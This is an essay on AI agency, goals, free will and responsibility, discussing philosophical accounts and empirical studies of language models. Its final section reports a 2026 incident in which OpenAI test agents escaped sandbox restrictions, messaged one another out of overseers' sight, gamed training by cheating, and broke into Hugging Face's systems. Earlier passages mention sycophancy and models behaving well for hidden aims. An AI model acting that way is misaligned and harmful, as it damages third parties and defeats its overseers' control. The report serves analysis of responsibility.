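Critics sometimes call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they only produce text that statistically fits their input. Models also answer inconsistently when prompted in different ways, which is a reason to doubt that they have stable beliefs. In reply, List cites the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argued in 2025 that beliefs might help a model predict text. An accurate picture of the world helps a person plan a trip from Prague to Toronto, and it might also help a system predict how a description of that trip will continue. Levinstein and Herrmann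 conclude that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

List counts something as an agent only if explaining it in terms of choices is clearly better than the alternatives. Being complicated is not enough. We can't explain a thunderstorm molecule by molecule, but saying that it wants to rain doesn't help us either. By this standard he rules out thermostats and chess computers. He argues that a chess computer can be described as a mechanism that takes each position to the next by a fixed rule. In a footnote, he admits that this description may still include a goal, if the only way to state the rule is to say that the computer picks the move that scores best.

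### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), a paper by DeepMind researchers, tries to make the idea more exact by turning it into a calculation that compares two descriptions of a system. A device description is a rule that gives an output for each input. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually does whatever best achieves it.

A falling stone is easier to describe as a device than as an agent, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls along a parabola. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, includes a network that can play well just by reacting to the board. Fully describing the network's mechanism would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is very short. This makes the network look more like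 an agent than List considers a chess computer to be.

Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle was a device, its next move depended only on its last move and on what was in front of it. If it was an agent, it was heading for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some mistakes. The method starts with even odds and calculates

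P(agent) = A / (A + D)

where A is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the triangle's moves, and D is the same for the device descriptions. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, A was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ and D about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸, so the odds were over 900 to 1 that it was an agent. The table gives approximate odds for five of the paths they tried.

| What the triangle did | Verdict | Odds |
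|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | device | over 100 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | device | over 10 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | agent | over 900 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of the 36 it needed | agent | about 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | device | about 12 to 1 |

An inefficient path to the blue balloon could still count as strong evidence of a goal, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. The random path fitted neither description well, and the triangle was classified as a device only because the agent description fitted slightly worse. The classifications also depend on which goals the observer considers. If running in circles had been one of those goals, the circling triangle might have counted as an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective.

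In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) objected that this method looks only at what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. They proposed that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. There is ice on the floor, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the wrong side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

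0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it tries to go left, its chance is only 0.30. Suppose that an experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, and the mouse has enough trials to find this out. If it starts going left, it was not simply built to go right. The experimenter could also make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slips the wrong way, and a mouse that wants cheese should then set off away from it.

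This kind of experiment can also distinguish goals from means. The ice matters to the mouse only because the mouse's position affects whether it gets the cheese. If the experimenter removes that connection, changes to the ice should no longer affect what the mouse does. The cheese is the goal because getting it would matter to the mouse even if it led to nothing else.

A thermostat fails this test because it would still turn the heater on when the room is cold, even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. The designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They make a similar point about a network that learns by trial and error. Its training process adapts, but the finished network generally doesn't, because its weights no longer change.

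That verdict seems to fit a language model in a harness less well, because the model can read about the effects of its actions. If it finds out that a command for saving files now deletes them, it can use another command without any change to its weights. Kenton and colleagues point out that we can easily tell a person that an action has new consequences, and we can tell a language model too. A model that uses this information well passes their test in that situation. But the test shows whether a system steers towards a result, not whether the goal is the system's own.

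### Measuring effort

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities to reach a goal given in a prompt. They wanted to separate this from skill, since a poor builder may be trying hard and a good one may be careless. Their measure is

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (possible score − random score)

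where the possible score is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose that random choices produce a tower 15 cm high on average, that a model's abilities would allow 17 cm, and that it builds one of 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75.

In one task, the models had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. They could measure each block as often as they liked, but the measurements were typically wrong by about 10%, and they were told in the prompt that repeating a measurement would help. To find out how well each model could measure, the researchers also asked it to measure a single block as a separate task. Every model measured each block significantly fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In a similar task with two towers, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements,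 and then continued without taking any. The towers it built were not the best possible.

Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order in all four main tasks, which suggests that the tests measured something fairly stable. But the four main tasks involved at most five blocks, and the researchers ran the tests in March and April 2025, before companies released much more capable models.

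The results don't show whether a model is an agent. A thermostat that keeps a room as close to 20 degrees as its heater allows would get a perfect score, and a bored student would still be an agent despite a low one. As Everitt and colleagues say, they measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and a model may have learned conflicting aims in training, such as keeping its answers short.

### Looking inside the model

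Behaviour may also be a poor guide to a system's goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good performance becomes weaker evidence of good aims as AI systems get more capable, since a system may behave well because doing so serves other aims. Researchers have therefore also looked for goals and beliefs in models' internal states.

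List cites a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encode where places are and when events happened. But information could be present in a network without affecting what it does, just as a car's number plate identifies the car without affecting how it drives. Researchers have to change a state and observe the network's behaviour to find out whether that state affects it.

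Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on the board game Othello. They gave it only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. Inside the model, they found a pattern of activity that encoded which discs were on which squares. When they altered this pattern as if one disc had changed colour, the model began to predict moves that would be legal on the altered board. The pattern works somewhat like a belief about the board, because the model's predictions depend on it.

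*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports something more like an intention. Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers detected activity representing "rabbit" before the model had written any of that line. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they put in activity for "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

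So the model had chosen the last word in advance and wrote the rest of the line to lead up to it, although it produces text one token at a time. The planned word is also a difference-making cause of the line, much as the committee member's intention was of her vote. This is good evidence against Rehak's claim that AI systems have no internal representation. It is weaker evidence that the model has goals of its own, since the plan covered a single line of verse and the model rhymed because someone had asked it to. A critic can also accept all these experiments and still argue that the activity means "rabbit" only to the people studying the model, not to the model itself.

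### Meaning and the Chinese room

Searle made the best-known argument for that denial in 1980. He imagined himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in strings of symbols, and he follows the rules to choose which strings to pass back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are exchanging notes with a Chinese speaker. But Searle doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and he is doing just what a computer does when it runs a program. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

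The obvious reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese, just as a Chinese speaker does even though none of their neurons do. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics say that if he could do this, his brain would be running a second mind that understands Chinese, even though he does not. A second mind in the same brain sounds strange, but so does memorising the rulebook, which would have to be extremely long.

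Searle accepted mechanism: he thought the brain is a machine, and that another machine could think if it had the same causal powers. In his view, a program lacks those powers because it is only a pattern of symbol handling that many different physical systems could carry out. This is a serious attempt to explain why "only neurons" and "only an algorithm" are different. But he never explained which powers of neurons produce meaning, or how, so his account gives no way to check whether a computer has them.

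Keshet applies the same idea to language models, using the example of a thermometer. If someone thinks there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, they are mistaken. A thermometer that shows 22 degrees in an 18-degree room has malfunctioned, but it is not mistaken, because the number means nothing to it. The number has only derived intentionality, since its meaning comes from the people who make and read the thermometer. Keshet thinks the same is true of a model's text. The model learns how words relate to other words, without any contact with the things the words are about. He accepts that some models also process images and sound, but cites evidence that they still rely too heavily on text and often describe things that are not there.

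One reply is that training can give a model's states a meaning that doesn't depend on anyone reading them. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan developed a theory of this kind for animals. A frog will snap at a small lead pellet as well as a fly. On her view, the signal that triggers the snap is about food, because such signals helped the frog's ancestors survive by leading them to catch food. So the frog is mistaken about the pellet, even if nobody is there to interpret the signal.

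Training could do for a model what natural selection did for the frog. If a pattern in the Othello model survived training because it matched the board, then it may be about the board, and wrong when the board is different. Keshet says that training rewards only statistical fit to human text, regardless of truth. This leaves out later training, in which many developers reward a model for results, such as a program that passes its tests or a correct answer in mathematics. States survive this training partly because they get things right.

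Keshet could object that developers chose the training method, so any meaning it produces still comes from them. But people breed and train sheepdogs for their own purposes, and a sheepdog's perception of a sheep is still its own. Words may also get their meaning from how a community uses them. Most of us could not tell an elm from a beech, yet we can talk about elms because we learned the word from people who use it for those trees. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a language model's words might refer to things for the same reason. This reply works better for the model's words than for its own states, since a parrot also learns its words from people. Neither reply shows that models understand anything, but together they weaken the assumption that a model could have only derived meaning.

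### Does a model commit itself to anything?

Keshet's second objection is that a model is not committed to what it writes. Someone who makes a promise can later recognise that they kept or broke it. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises and, in another conversation, justify breaking one. In Keshet's view, it cannot reconcile these statements or treat either as binding, because it has no point of view from which to accept one as its own.

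Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, makes a similar argument using the ideas of the American philosopher Robert Brandom. On this account, someone who makes a claim takes on a commitment that others can challenge, and loses some standing if they can't defend it. Fenoglio thinks that only the human in a conversation with a model does this, and that no behaviour by the model could show otherwise, because commitment is a position in a social practice rather than an ability. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a position.

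The evidence on whether models can recognise their own states is mixed. Fenoglio describes experiments by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who inserted the activity for a known concept into a model and examined the model's reports about its own state. Lindsey found a limited and highly unreliable ability to notice such changes. Fenoglio accepts this finding but denies that it matters, because even a reliable self-report is not a commitment.

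These arguments bear more on responsibility than on agency. Keshet's stated subject is moral responsibility, and there it does seem to matter whether a model can answer for what it does. But a wolf hunts in order to eat, even though it makes no promises, gives no reasons and cannot reconcile its views. If having goals required commitments, wolves and babies would have no goals, so a system could lack commitments and still be an agent of a simpler kind.

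### Organisms and watches

Wolves, unlike computers, are also alive, and some philosophers and biologists think that only living things can have goals of their own. The argument goes back to Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). Kant wrote that one wheel in a watch moves another but doesn't produce it. Nor does a watch replace its missing parts, repair itself or reproduce, as a tree does. A tree's branches grow leaves, and the leaves keep the branches alive. He concluded that an organism is more than a machine, and that nobody would ever explain even a blade of grass by mechanical laws alone, as Newton had explained the planets.

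Kant thought we have to describe organisms in terms of purposes to study them, but that we can't know whether the purposes are really there. His modern successors think they are. They argue that a bacterium will fall apart if it stops looking for food, whereas a watch that stops is a loss only to its owner. So on their view, food is good for the bacterium because of how the bacterium is organised, whatever anyone thinks about it.

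This gives a clear meaning to the phrase "goals of its own". Fourie lists three conditions that philosophers in this tradition use:

- **Individuality.** The system draws its own boundary, as a cell does by building its membrane.
- **Normativity.** Its own conditions for continuing to exist determine what counts as success or failure.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** It actively regulates its exchanges with its surroundings.

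The third condition helps exclude things like candle flames. A flame keeps itself going by melting wax and drawing in air, but it doesn't seek out more wax. Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros applied the three conditions to language models and concluded that they are not agents. A model doesn't build or repair the computers it runs on, people decide whether "the model" includes its harness, and the model usually runs only when someone sends it a prompt.

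The biologist Johannes Jaeger argued in 2024 that AI systems only mimic agency. Organisms make themselves and can set their own goals, while an algorithm gets its goals and its environment from somebody else. He also argued that an algorithm works in a small world, where somebody has already defined the problem, while organisms live in a large world, where most problems are badly defined and they first have to work out what is relevant.

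Jaeger, Andrea Roli and Stuart Kauffman argued in 2022 that algorithms can't match organisms' ability to find new uses for things, because nobody can list all the uses in advance. Kauffman often gives the example of a screwdriver, which can open a tin of paint or wedge a door. But that doesn't mean an algorithm can't find a use that nobody listed. A language model can suggest new uses for a screwdriver although no programmer gave it a list. The three could object that the model draws on what people have written, but people also draw on what they have learned. To show that no algorithm could match this ability, Jaeger and his colleagues would need to identify a process in living things that no computer can simulate, and nobody has found one.

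The argument from self-maintenance is stronger, because it doesn't depend on what a computer can simulate. A simulated cell would repair only a simulated membrane, and engineers would still have to repair the computer. This argument may rule out software as such, but it doesn't rule out every artefact. If chemists built a cell from scratch and it fed and repaired itself, it would meet all three conditions. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, reserve the word "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, and write that "currently" only organisms seem to qualify. A robot that found its own power and replaced its own worn-out parts would be a borderline case.

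It is still unclear why a goal has to depend on staying alive. A hunger striker may starve for a political cause, and a parent may die to save a child. These goals are as much their own as the goal of eating, although they work against survival. Defenders of the organism argument can say that only a living thing could have come to care about anything. Caring may have begun this way on Earth, but they would still have to show that it could not begin any other way.

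### Kinds and degrees of agency

Some writers assess AI systems on several dimensions of agency instead of giving a simple yes or no. In Fourie's summary, the philosopher Leonard Dung identifies five dimensions, which are goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel profile each system by its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. A chess program would rate high on planning but very low on generality. A language model in a harness would be much more general, but less autonomous if it has to wait for instructions. These distinctions help in deciding how closely to supervise a system, since a highly autonomous system that can do very little may be less dangerous than a powerful one that needs permission for each step.

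Fourie's own typology classifies agency by kind, not degree. It distinguishes moral from legal agency, individuals from groups, and human from non-human agents. Of the eight resulting combinations, Fourie calls three conventional, three contested and two controversial. A company, for example, is conventionally a legal agent, because it can own property and sign contracts in its own name. The two controversial combinations are legal agency and moral agency for an individual AI system. The typology separates legal from moral agency because an entity may be able to change legal rights and duties without having the inner motives that moral agency requires.

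Neither approach resolves the disagreement about whose goals an AI system pursues. A bacterium plans almost nothing and can do very few things, so it would score much lower than a language model in a harness on most of these dimensions. Jaeger would still call the bacterium an agent and the language model a mimic. Higher scores for the model would not change his mind, because he thinks it has no goals of its own.

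## Does any present AI system have free will?

Anyone who agrees with Jaeger that AI systems only mimic agency will also deny that they have free will. But a system could have goals of its own and still not be free, since a person acting from a compulsion has goals too. List proposes three conditions that a system must meet to have free will:

- **Intentional agency.** It acts towards goals because of its beliefs and desires.
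- **Alternative possibilities.** It has more than one course of action to choose from.
- **Causal control.** Its intentional states, such as beliefs and intentions, are the difference-making causes of its actions.

List thinks these conditions match how we judge people. A judge who sentences someone for a planned crime assumes that the offender met all three, but would not assume this of someone who did harm while sleepwalking. As with agency, List would say that a system has free will only if describing it as making choices is clearly the better explanation. He offers these criteria without claiming that any current system meets them.

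List argues that a system that meets the first condition also meets the second, even though the second may look like the hardest for a computer to meet. When political scientists explain a vote, they assume that the voter had several parties to choose from, compared them, and picked one on that basis. Explanations in terms of goals generally assume such options, so if we need one to explain what an AI system did, we are already treating the system as having options. For example, someone who asks why a self-driving car drove through a junction usually wants to know why it did that instead of stopping.

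This argument relies on List's view that a choice can be open at the level of psychology even if everything below that level is deterministic. Critics who reject that view for people will reject it for cars too. They can agree that the car compared two options and still say that it could have taken only one of them.

### Applying the test to four systems

A thermostat and a chess program fail the test, since List counts neither as an agent. His verdict on the chess program is less convincing, because we may be unable to state the program's rule without mentioning its goal. It might be more accurate to say that a chess program makes choices of a very narrow kind, which would fit List's remark that judgements of free will may come in degrees.

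Whether a chatbot has free will seems to depend on which of its replies we consider. If someone asks for the capital of France and the chatbot writes "Paris", we gain nothing by saying that it chose Paris over Lyon. But suppose someone asks for a cheap way to get from Prague to Vienna, and the chatbot suggests a bus. If it would have suggested a train to someone who wanted comfort, its representation of what the user wants may have determined the suggestion. Anthropic's experiment with the rhyming couplet shows that a state of this kind can control what a model writes. But chatbots also give different advice when someone merely rewords a question, and in those cases no stable goal seems to control the reply.

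The strongest candidate in 2026 is a language model running in a harness that lets it work on a task for hours without further instructions. Suppose an engineer asks such an agent to find out why a program keeps crashing. It reads the error messages, suspects the database, runs a test that rules the database out, and turns to the network code. We can explain why these steps belong together by saying that the agent was looking for the fault and thought the database was the most likely place. We can also predict that it would have started with the network code if the error messages had been different. A list of token probabilities would account for each step separately, but it would give us neither the explanation nor the prediction. By List's criteria, an agent like this probably has free will, at least while it is working.

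The conclusion is less dramatic than it sounds, because List's conditions are fairly easy to meet. He thinks that companies and other well-organised groups meet them too, so a reader who finds it absurd that a company has free will has a reason to think the conditions are too weak. List has a good answer to a related objection, that it might seem just as absurd for a phone to acquire free will when its owner installs an app. He says that free will would belong to the whole AI system rather than the device running it, just as we attribute free will to a person rather than a brain.

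### Martela's stronger claim

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychologist at Aalto University in Finland, claims that some present AI systems have free will. Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* reprints the abstract of his 2025 paper, which applies List's three conditions to Voyager, a 2023 program that plays the computer game Minecraft, and to Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. Martela argues that the only viable way to explain what either of them does is to assume that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he says that we need to assume this to understand and predict the latest AI agents.

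The claim about present systems depends on Voyager, because the drone is imaginary. Minecraft players dig up materials and use them to make tools. Voyager's harness prompts a language model to suggest the next task, given what Voyager is carrying and what is nearby. If Voyager has a wooden pickaxe and is standing near some stone, the model may suggest making a stone pickaxe. The model then writes a short program to carry out the task, corrects it if the game returns an error, and saves it for later if it works.

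An engineer could describe Voyager without attributing goals to it, by saying that the harness requests a task and then a program from the language model, and runs the program. This explains why Voyager always has something to do, but not why it went for the stone. Martela therefore has a good case that we explain Voyager better by mentioning its goals. It is harder to show that no other explanation is viable, because that depends partly on how well anyone understands the language model.

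Martela says these systems have "functional" free will. We test for it by observing whether we need to assume free will to understand and predict what a system does. He does not claim that they are conscious, or that they have "physical" free will, in which intentions alter physical chains of causes. List agrees with much of this but rejects the distinction because it may suggest that functional free will is a lesser kind. He thinks free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind for a system to lack. List seems to be right. If physical free will meant changing what the laws of physics would otherwise produce, there is no evidence that people have it either.

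*Moral Agency in Silico* (Porter, 2024) tests how language models handle moral dilemmas. The models changed their choices in response to new information and to inconsistencies in their answers, which Porter takes as a sign that they have some degree of free will. But a system that responds to reasons should also resist bad ones, and models do not always do this. Aalto University's article mentions a ChatGPT update that OpenAI had recently withdrawn because it was sycophantic. A model that gives way to whatever a user says is responding to pressure rather than to reasons, so Porter's argument needs evidence that the models can tell good reasons from bad ones.

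### Would understanding a system remove its freedom?

List says that we may treat an AI system as we treat people if it is so complex that explaining it without intentions is "practically infeasible". A critic could object that this criterion measures our ignorance. If researchers worked out exactly how an agent's network operates, a mechanical explanation would become feasible, and the agent would seem to lose its free will although nothing inside it had changed.

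List can reply that a successful explanation is only evidence of free will. If researchers found a better explanation that didn't refer to choices, they would have discovered that the agent was never free. This avoids the odd result that an agent could lose its freedom because researchers found a new explanation. But it also means we should not be very confident about whether present systems have free will while we understand them so poorly.

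Understanding a system better does not necessarily get rid of its goals. Researchers who looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku found a plan there. If they had found a huge table of stored couplets instead, we would have had good reason to stop talking about plans. List's third condition, that an agent's actions vary with its goals, is therefore a better guide than whether a mechanical explanation is feasible, because it does not depend on how much anyone knows about the agent. List also thinks that the demand for explainable AI gives engineers a reason to build systems with stable and recognisable goals. If he is right, making AI systems easier to understand could bring them closer to having free will.

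### Waiting for a prompt

Many AI systems do nothing until someone tells them to. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that we should see such machines as taking part in collaborations that people start, supervise and manage, rather than as acting on their own.

List replies that a system needs free will only while it is making choices, and he compares an idle system to a hibernating animal. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for a long time and responds to threats nobody had described to it in advance. Similarly, a doctor on call may wait all night for the phone to ring, but she still chooses how to treat the patient.

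The doctor could also ignore the phone, though, while a chatbot can refuse a request but usually has to reply. This limits what a chatbot can choose to do, but it doesn't show that the chatbot chooses nothing. Nyholm's point about supervision is stronger. A person who has to approve each step an agent takes has much of the control, but the point applies less as people leave agents to work alone for longer.

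### Does free will require consciousness?

List thinks that free will and consciousness are separate. Consciousness is a matter of what it is like to be something, while we can check his three conditions for free will from outside. A being that behaved exactly like a person could in principle meet all three without feeling anything, while one that had experiences but never chose or controlled anything would meet none.

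A critique of List from Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that he has described something less than free will. It distinguishes three levels:

1. **Functional autonomy.** The system pursues fixed goals flexibly, without a person guiding it as it works.
2. **Strong free will.** It can also revise its ultimate goals in the light of its values.
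3. **Moral responsibility.** It can also respond to moral norms and reflect on its reasons.

On this view, List's conditions describe only the first level, and no present AI system goes beyond it. A self-driving car can find another route to the airport, but it cannot decide that something else is more worth doing than driving people to airports. According to the critique, a system could revise its ultimate goals only if it cared about its values, and caring requires feelings such as guilt and pride.

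The critique is right that List does not require a system to be able to revise its ultimate goals, but it misdescribes him in places. It claims he treats beliefs and goals as convenient summaries with no causal effect, whereas he thinks they are often the difference-making causes of what a system does.

In a chapter of *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience* (Feltz, Missal and Sims, 2020), Eddy Nahmias, Corey Hill Allen and Bradley Loveall suggest that an agent is free only if things can matter to it. For a choice to matter, the agent must be able to feel disappointed if the choice goes badly and pleased if it goes well. A robot without feelings might reason about its options in a complicated way, but it would not care which one it took. Semler (2025) lists several other writers who argue that AI systems cannot be moral agents without consciousness. Some think that deliberation and understanding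 require consciousness, and others think that moral judgement does.

A being that has never felt anything may still be able to control what it does, even if, as is plausible, nothing can matter to it. Dennett argued in 1984 that robots without consciousness could evaluate themselves and respond to the reasons we gave them just as well as we do, and he asked whether freedom depends on anything more. Revising a goal does not obviously require feelings either, since an agent could drop one aim because it conflicted with several others that it ranked higher. Denying that such an agent has free will because it feels nothing makes freedom depend on something that, if Huxley was right, may have no effect on behaviour. Those who think free will requires consciousness also have to admit that there is no agreed test for consciousness in AI systems.

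### When people call a machine free

List says that his conditions are meant to capture a commonsense understanding of free will. Several experiments suggest that common sense also includes consciousness.

In a 2015 study, the philosopher Joshua Shepherd asked 179 adults to imagine machines that look, talk and act just like people. Some participants read that the machines were conscious, meaning that they really felt pain, had emotions, saw colours and consciously deliberated. The rest read that the machines did none of this. In the story, one of the machines, Sal, sees a man leave his wallet in a coffee shop and either returns it or steals it. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how far they agreed that Sal acted of his own free will. The average was 4.98 for the conscious Sal and 2.97 for the non-conscious Sal, and it made no difference whether he returned the wallet or stole it.

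Nahmias and his colleagues wanted to know which part of consciousness people care about. In their first study, 324 students read about either robots or humans doing the same ordinary things, such as yelling after a car door slams on a hand, or hesitating between two kinds of cereal. The students rated the robots much lower on free will and moral responsibility, though the robots' average ratings were close to the middle of the scale.

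In the second study, 278 students read only about robots, which the researchers described as either conscious or not. The students rated the conscious robots higher for free will, but only by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and the difference was barely statistically significant. Ratings for moral responsibility did not differ significantly. The students also rated whether the robots could feel emotions, such as fear or guilt, and experience sensations, such as the smell of food. When the researchers took the emotion ratings into account, the difference in free will ratings almost disappeared. The sensation ratings did not help predict the free will ratings.

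This fits the idea that people connect freedom with caring, but it does not prove it. The researchers did not vary the robots' emotions separately, and students who already thought the robots were free may have been more willing to believe they had feelings. Other experiments have found that whether an agent's behaviour is determined affects how conscious people think it is, apparently by changing their beliefs about its freedom and choices.

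Shepherd found a much larger difference, possibly because he told participants that the non-conscious machines did not "consciously deliberate", which some may have taken to mean that the machines did not deliberate at all. The second study's description did not mention deliberation. In the supplement to *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will*, Sytsma and Snater list dictionary definitions of "conscious" that include "deliberate; intentional". If people had that meaning in mind, they may have denied Sal free will because they thought he did not act intentionally, and List would agree that free will requires intentional action.

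People seem much more willing to say that machines have beliefs than that they have feelings. Scientific American describes a study by Bryce Huebner in which participants accepted that a humanlike robot believes that triangles have three sides, but not that it feels happy when it gets what it wants. List cites a 2024 study by Astobiza of whether people believe that machines have minds and free will, and interprets the results as broadly negative. These findings are some evidence that List's conditions leave out part of what people ordinarily mean by free will, though how much is uncertain. They don't show that people are right to include feelings.

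### Goals that somebody else chose

The Sharif critique also objects that a goal supplied by developers is not the system's own, however cleverly the system pursues it. Voyager chose its own tasks, but its developers had told the language model that its ultimate goal was to discover as many different things as possible. The objection also applies to training, since developers decide which answers to reward.

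The argument that training makes an AI system unfree resembles the manipulation arguments against compatibilism. A trained model is in much the same position as Mele's Ernie, whom the goddess Diana designed, or Pereboom's Plum in the case where his community trained him to be selfish before he could resist. Developers know far less than Diana about what their creation will do, but this difference hardly matters, because Ernie would be just as free or unfree if Diana had forgotten her plan. Other people also shape our goals through upbringing, so training alone cannot show that an AI system is unfree unless upbringing threatens our freedom as well.

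A libertarian such as Kane can avoid this dilemma because he thinks undetermined choices also help form people's characters. A compatibilist has to find some other difference.

One suggested difference is that people can turn against their upbringing, as many do when they leave a strict religion. It is less clear that present AI systems can reject the values they learned in training. A model that refuses a user's request because of those values is not rejecting them. The difference is at most one of degree, though, since people who leave a religion also act on other values that came from somewhere.

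A better argument that models are unfree is that developers can keep interfering with them. Researchers can change a model's internal activity while it is writing a sentence, and a company can add a hidden instruction before the user's question, such as one to recommend its own products. This is closer to Pereboom's first case, in which neuroscientists press a button just before Plum reasons. A compatibilist who thinks that Plum's reasoning in that case is not his own can say the same about the model's recommendation. But the argument does not apply when nobody interferes with the model during a task.

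In both robot studies, some of the students who read about robots were told that the robots had been programmed with everything they needed, and others that the robots picked up skills from experience, as people do. This made no significant difference to any of the ratings. Nahmias and his colleagues suggest that the students may have kept picturing every robot as fully programmed.

### What each theory implies

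Some theories of free will require more than List's. In 1971 Frankfurt proposed that people act freely when they act on a desire they want to act on. An unwilling drug addict wants the drug but also wants not to give in to that desire, so he does not take it freely. A chatbot can write that it is glad to want to help people, but this is weak evidence that it has any such attitude, because training also shaped how it writes about itself.

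Language models can discuss moral reasons and often act on them. Fischer and Ravizza also require agents to see themselves as fair targets for praise and blame, and it is doubtful that language models do. Keshet would deny that a model responds to reasons at all, because he thinks its words mean nothing to it.

A theory can reject a purely mechanical account of free will and still allow that machines could have free will. *Free Will*, a preprint defending an anti-reductionist theory, holds that some free actions go beyond the laws at lower levels of reality, and that AI systems could perform them too.

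The table applies these theories, along with those of Hobbes, Kane, Clarke, Reid and Pereboom, to the four systems and to an ordinary adult. Most of these philosophers did not discuss such systems, so many of the answers are inferences from what they said about people.

| What freedom requires | Thermostat | Chess program | Chatbot | Long-running agent | Human adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes: no outside obstacles | Only as water is free | Only as water is free | More than water only if it has desires | More than water only if it has desires | Yes, unless something stops them |
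| List: three conditions | No | No, according to List | For some replies | Probably | Yes |
| Frankfurt: acting on desires one wants to act on | No | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Usually |
| Fischer and Ravizza: responding to reasons through a process of one's own | No | No | Partly | Partly | Usually |
| Keshet: meaning and commitments of one's own | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Nahmias and colleagues: being able to feel and care | No | No | Only if it has feelings | Only if it has feelings | Yes |
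| Kane: character formed partly by undetermined choices | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the brain works as he thought |
| Clarke and Reid: a power to begin one's own actions | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pereboom: being the kind of source that could deserve blame | No | No | No | No | Almost certainly not |

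## Who is responsible for what an AI system does?

Even if some long-running agents have free will by List's criteria, they have no money to pay for damage. Anyone they harm will look for a person or a company to hold responsible. But this may seem unfair if nobody told the agent to cause the harm or knew that it would.

### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents and intended them to work separately, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got round these restrictions, exchanged messages, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed".

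OpenAI had earlier warnings, however. In May, during training, agents started leaving messages for one another. Later that month an internal team noticed some of the messages and some forbidden use of the internet. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the tests resumed after the security team made repairs. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not realise that the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed, and failed to act on, several such signs. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

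OpenAI also found that its own training may have contributed. During one training run, agents tried more and more often to cheat in complicated ways, and the training rewarded them for it. The test also included 198 tasks, out of 898, that OpenAI's models had never solved, and the agents rarely gave up. Of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages, 93% were among those 198.

### The responsibility gap

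Andreas Matthias, who worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre, argued two decades earlier that learning machines would cause harm for which we could not fairly hold anyone responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly hold people responsible only for what they can control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and having a suitable choice of actions.
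2. The operator of an ordinary machine has this control, because the manual describes what the machine will do. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A learning machine changes its behaviour while it is in use, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. So neither of them has enough control, and nobody is responsible.

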